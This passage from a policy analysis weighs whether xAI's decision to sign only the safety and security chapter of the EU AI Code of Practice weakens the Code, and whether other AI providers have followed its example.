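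Signing only the safety and security chapter doesn't show that xAI values safety more than copyright or transparency. xAI could have signed because it agreed with the chapter, needed the guidance, or expected compliance to be a small burden, and the signature alone doesn't show which.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed a voluntary safety pledge after meeting President Trump in September 2026. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls, and relies on self-regulation. Meta signed it despite having refused the EU Code entirely, so xAI's signature on the pledge is weak evidence of an unusual interest in safety. Its EU signature means more, because the AI Office checks whether signatories keep to the Code and can act if they break the law behind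 it.

### Whether signing one chapter sets a bad precedent

#### The case that it weakens the Code

No named critic appears to have argued at length that xAI's choice damaged the Code. The closest comments are about signing in general. Marcelin and Apraxine call securing the signatures of all major providers "an important step". The day before xAI's announcement, the Italian lawyer Giulio Uras told Jackson that the Code's voluntary nature "fosters fragmented compliance strategies".

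The Code is supposed to give the AI Office one set of measures to check, and partial signing undermines that. If every company dropped the chapter it liked least, the AI Office would have to assess different measures devised by each company. Rivals would see that they could reject provisions they disliked and still be listed as signatories on the Commission's page. The drafters would also have less reason to seek compromises, since a company could leave out any chapter where it lost the argument.

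Rightsholders would probably lose the most. Complete Music Update (2025) reports that creators' groups already felt "largely ignored" in the drafting, and they get even less from a copyright chapter that developers can choose not to sign.

#### The case that one chapter is better than none

The safety chapter, however, covers what are arguably the gravest risks, including attacks with biological weapons and loss of control over a model. Campos's talk fits this view, since he included xAI in his list of signatories and so treated it as part of the group that matters for safety. xAI also still has copyright and transparency duties under the Act, which limits the damage from its not signing those chapters.

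If xAI would have refused to sign the whole Code, letting companies sign individual chapters secured its commitment to the one on safety and security. But if xAI would have signed the whole Code had that been the only way to sign, the option let it skip the chapters on transparency and copyright.

The second possibility seems more likely. xAI stated its objections strongly, and it still had not signed the other chapters by September 2026, a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, though it could have done so at any time. This evidence is indirect, since xAI has never said what it would have done.

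*AI model providers told they can opt out* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission had confirmed by 17 July 2025, two weeks before xAI's post, that companies could choose which chapters to sign. Criticism of partial signing therefore applies mostly to the Commission.

#### Whether other providers have followed

In September 2026, xAI was still the only single-chapter signatory on the European Commission's list, so the fear that other providers would soon choose which chapters to sign does not appear to have come true so far.

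That is only modest evidence against the fear, because most of the large American developers had already signed the whole Code. They could withdraw and sign again for one chapter, but they would lose benefits they already have. Companies that have signed nothing, such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are more likely to follow xAI. If one of them signed only the safety chapter, the Code would gain a commitment and lose none, so xAI's precedent would help.

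Such a company might also gain some influence over how the Code works. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently.

The Commission can also strengthen the Code without relying on signatures. Marcelin and Apraxine explain that it may approve the Code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU decision that would give the Code "general validity" across the EU. Experts from the member states could block approval by a qualified majority. It isn't clear how much approval would change for a provider that had refused a chapter, since the Act would still allow it to prove compliance by other adequate means.
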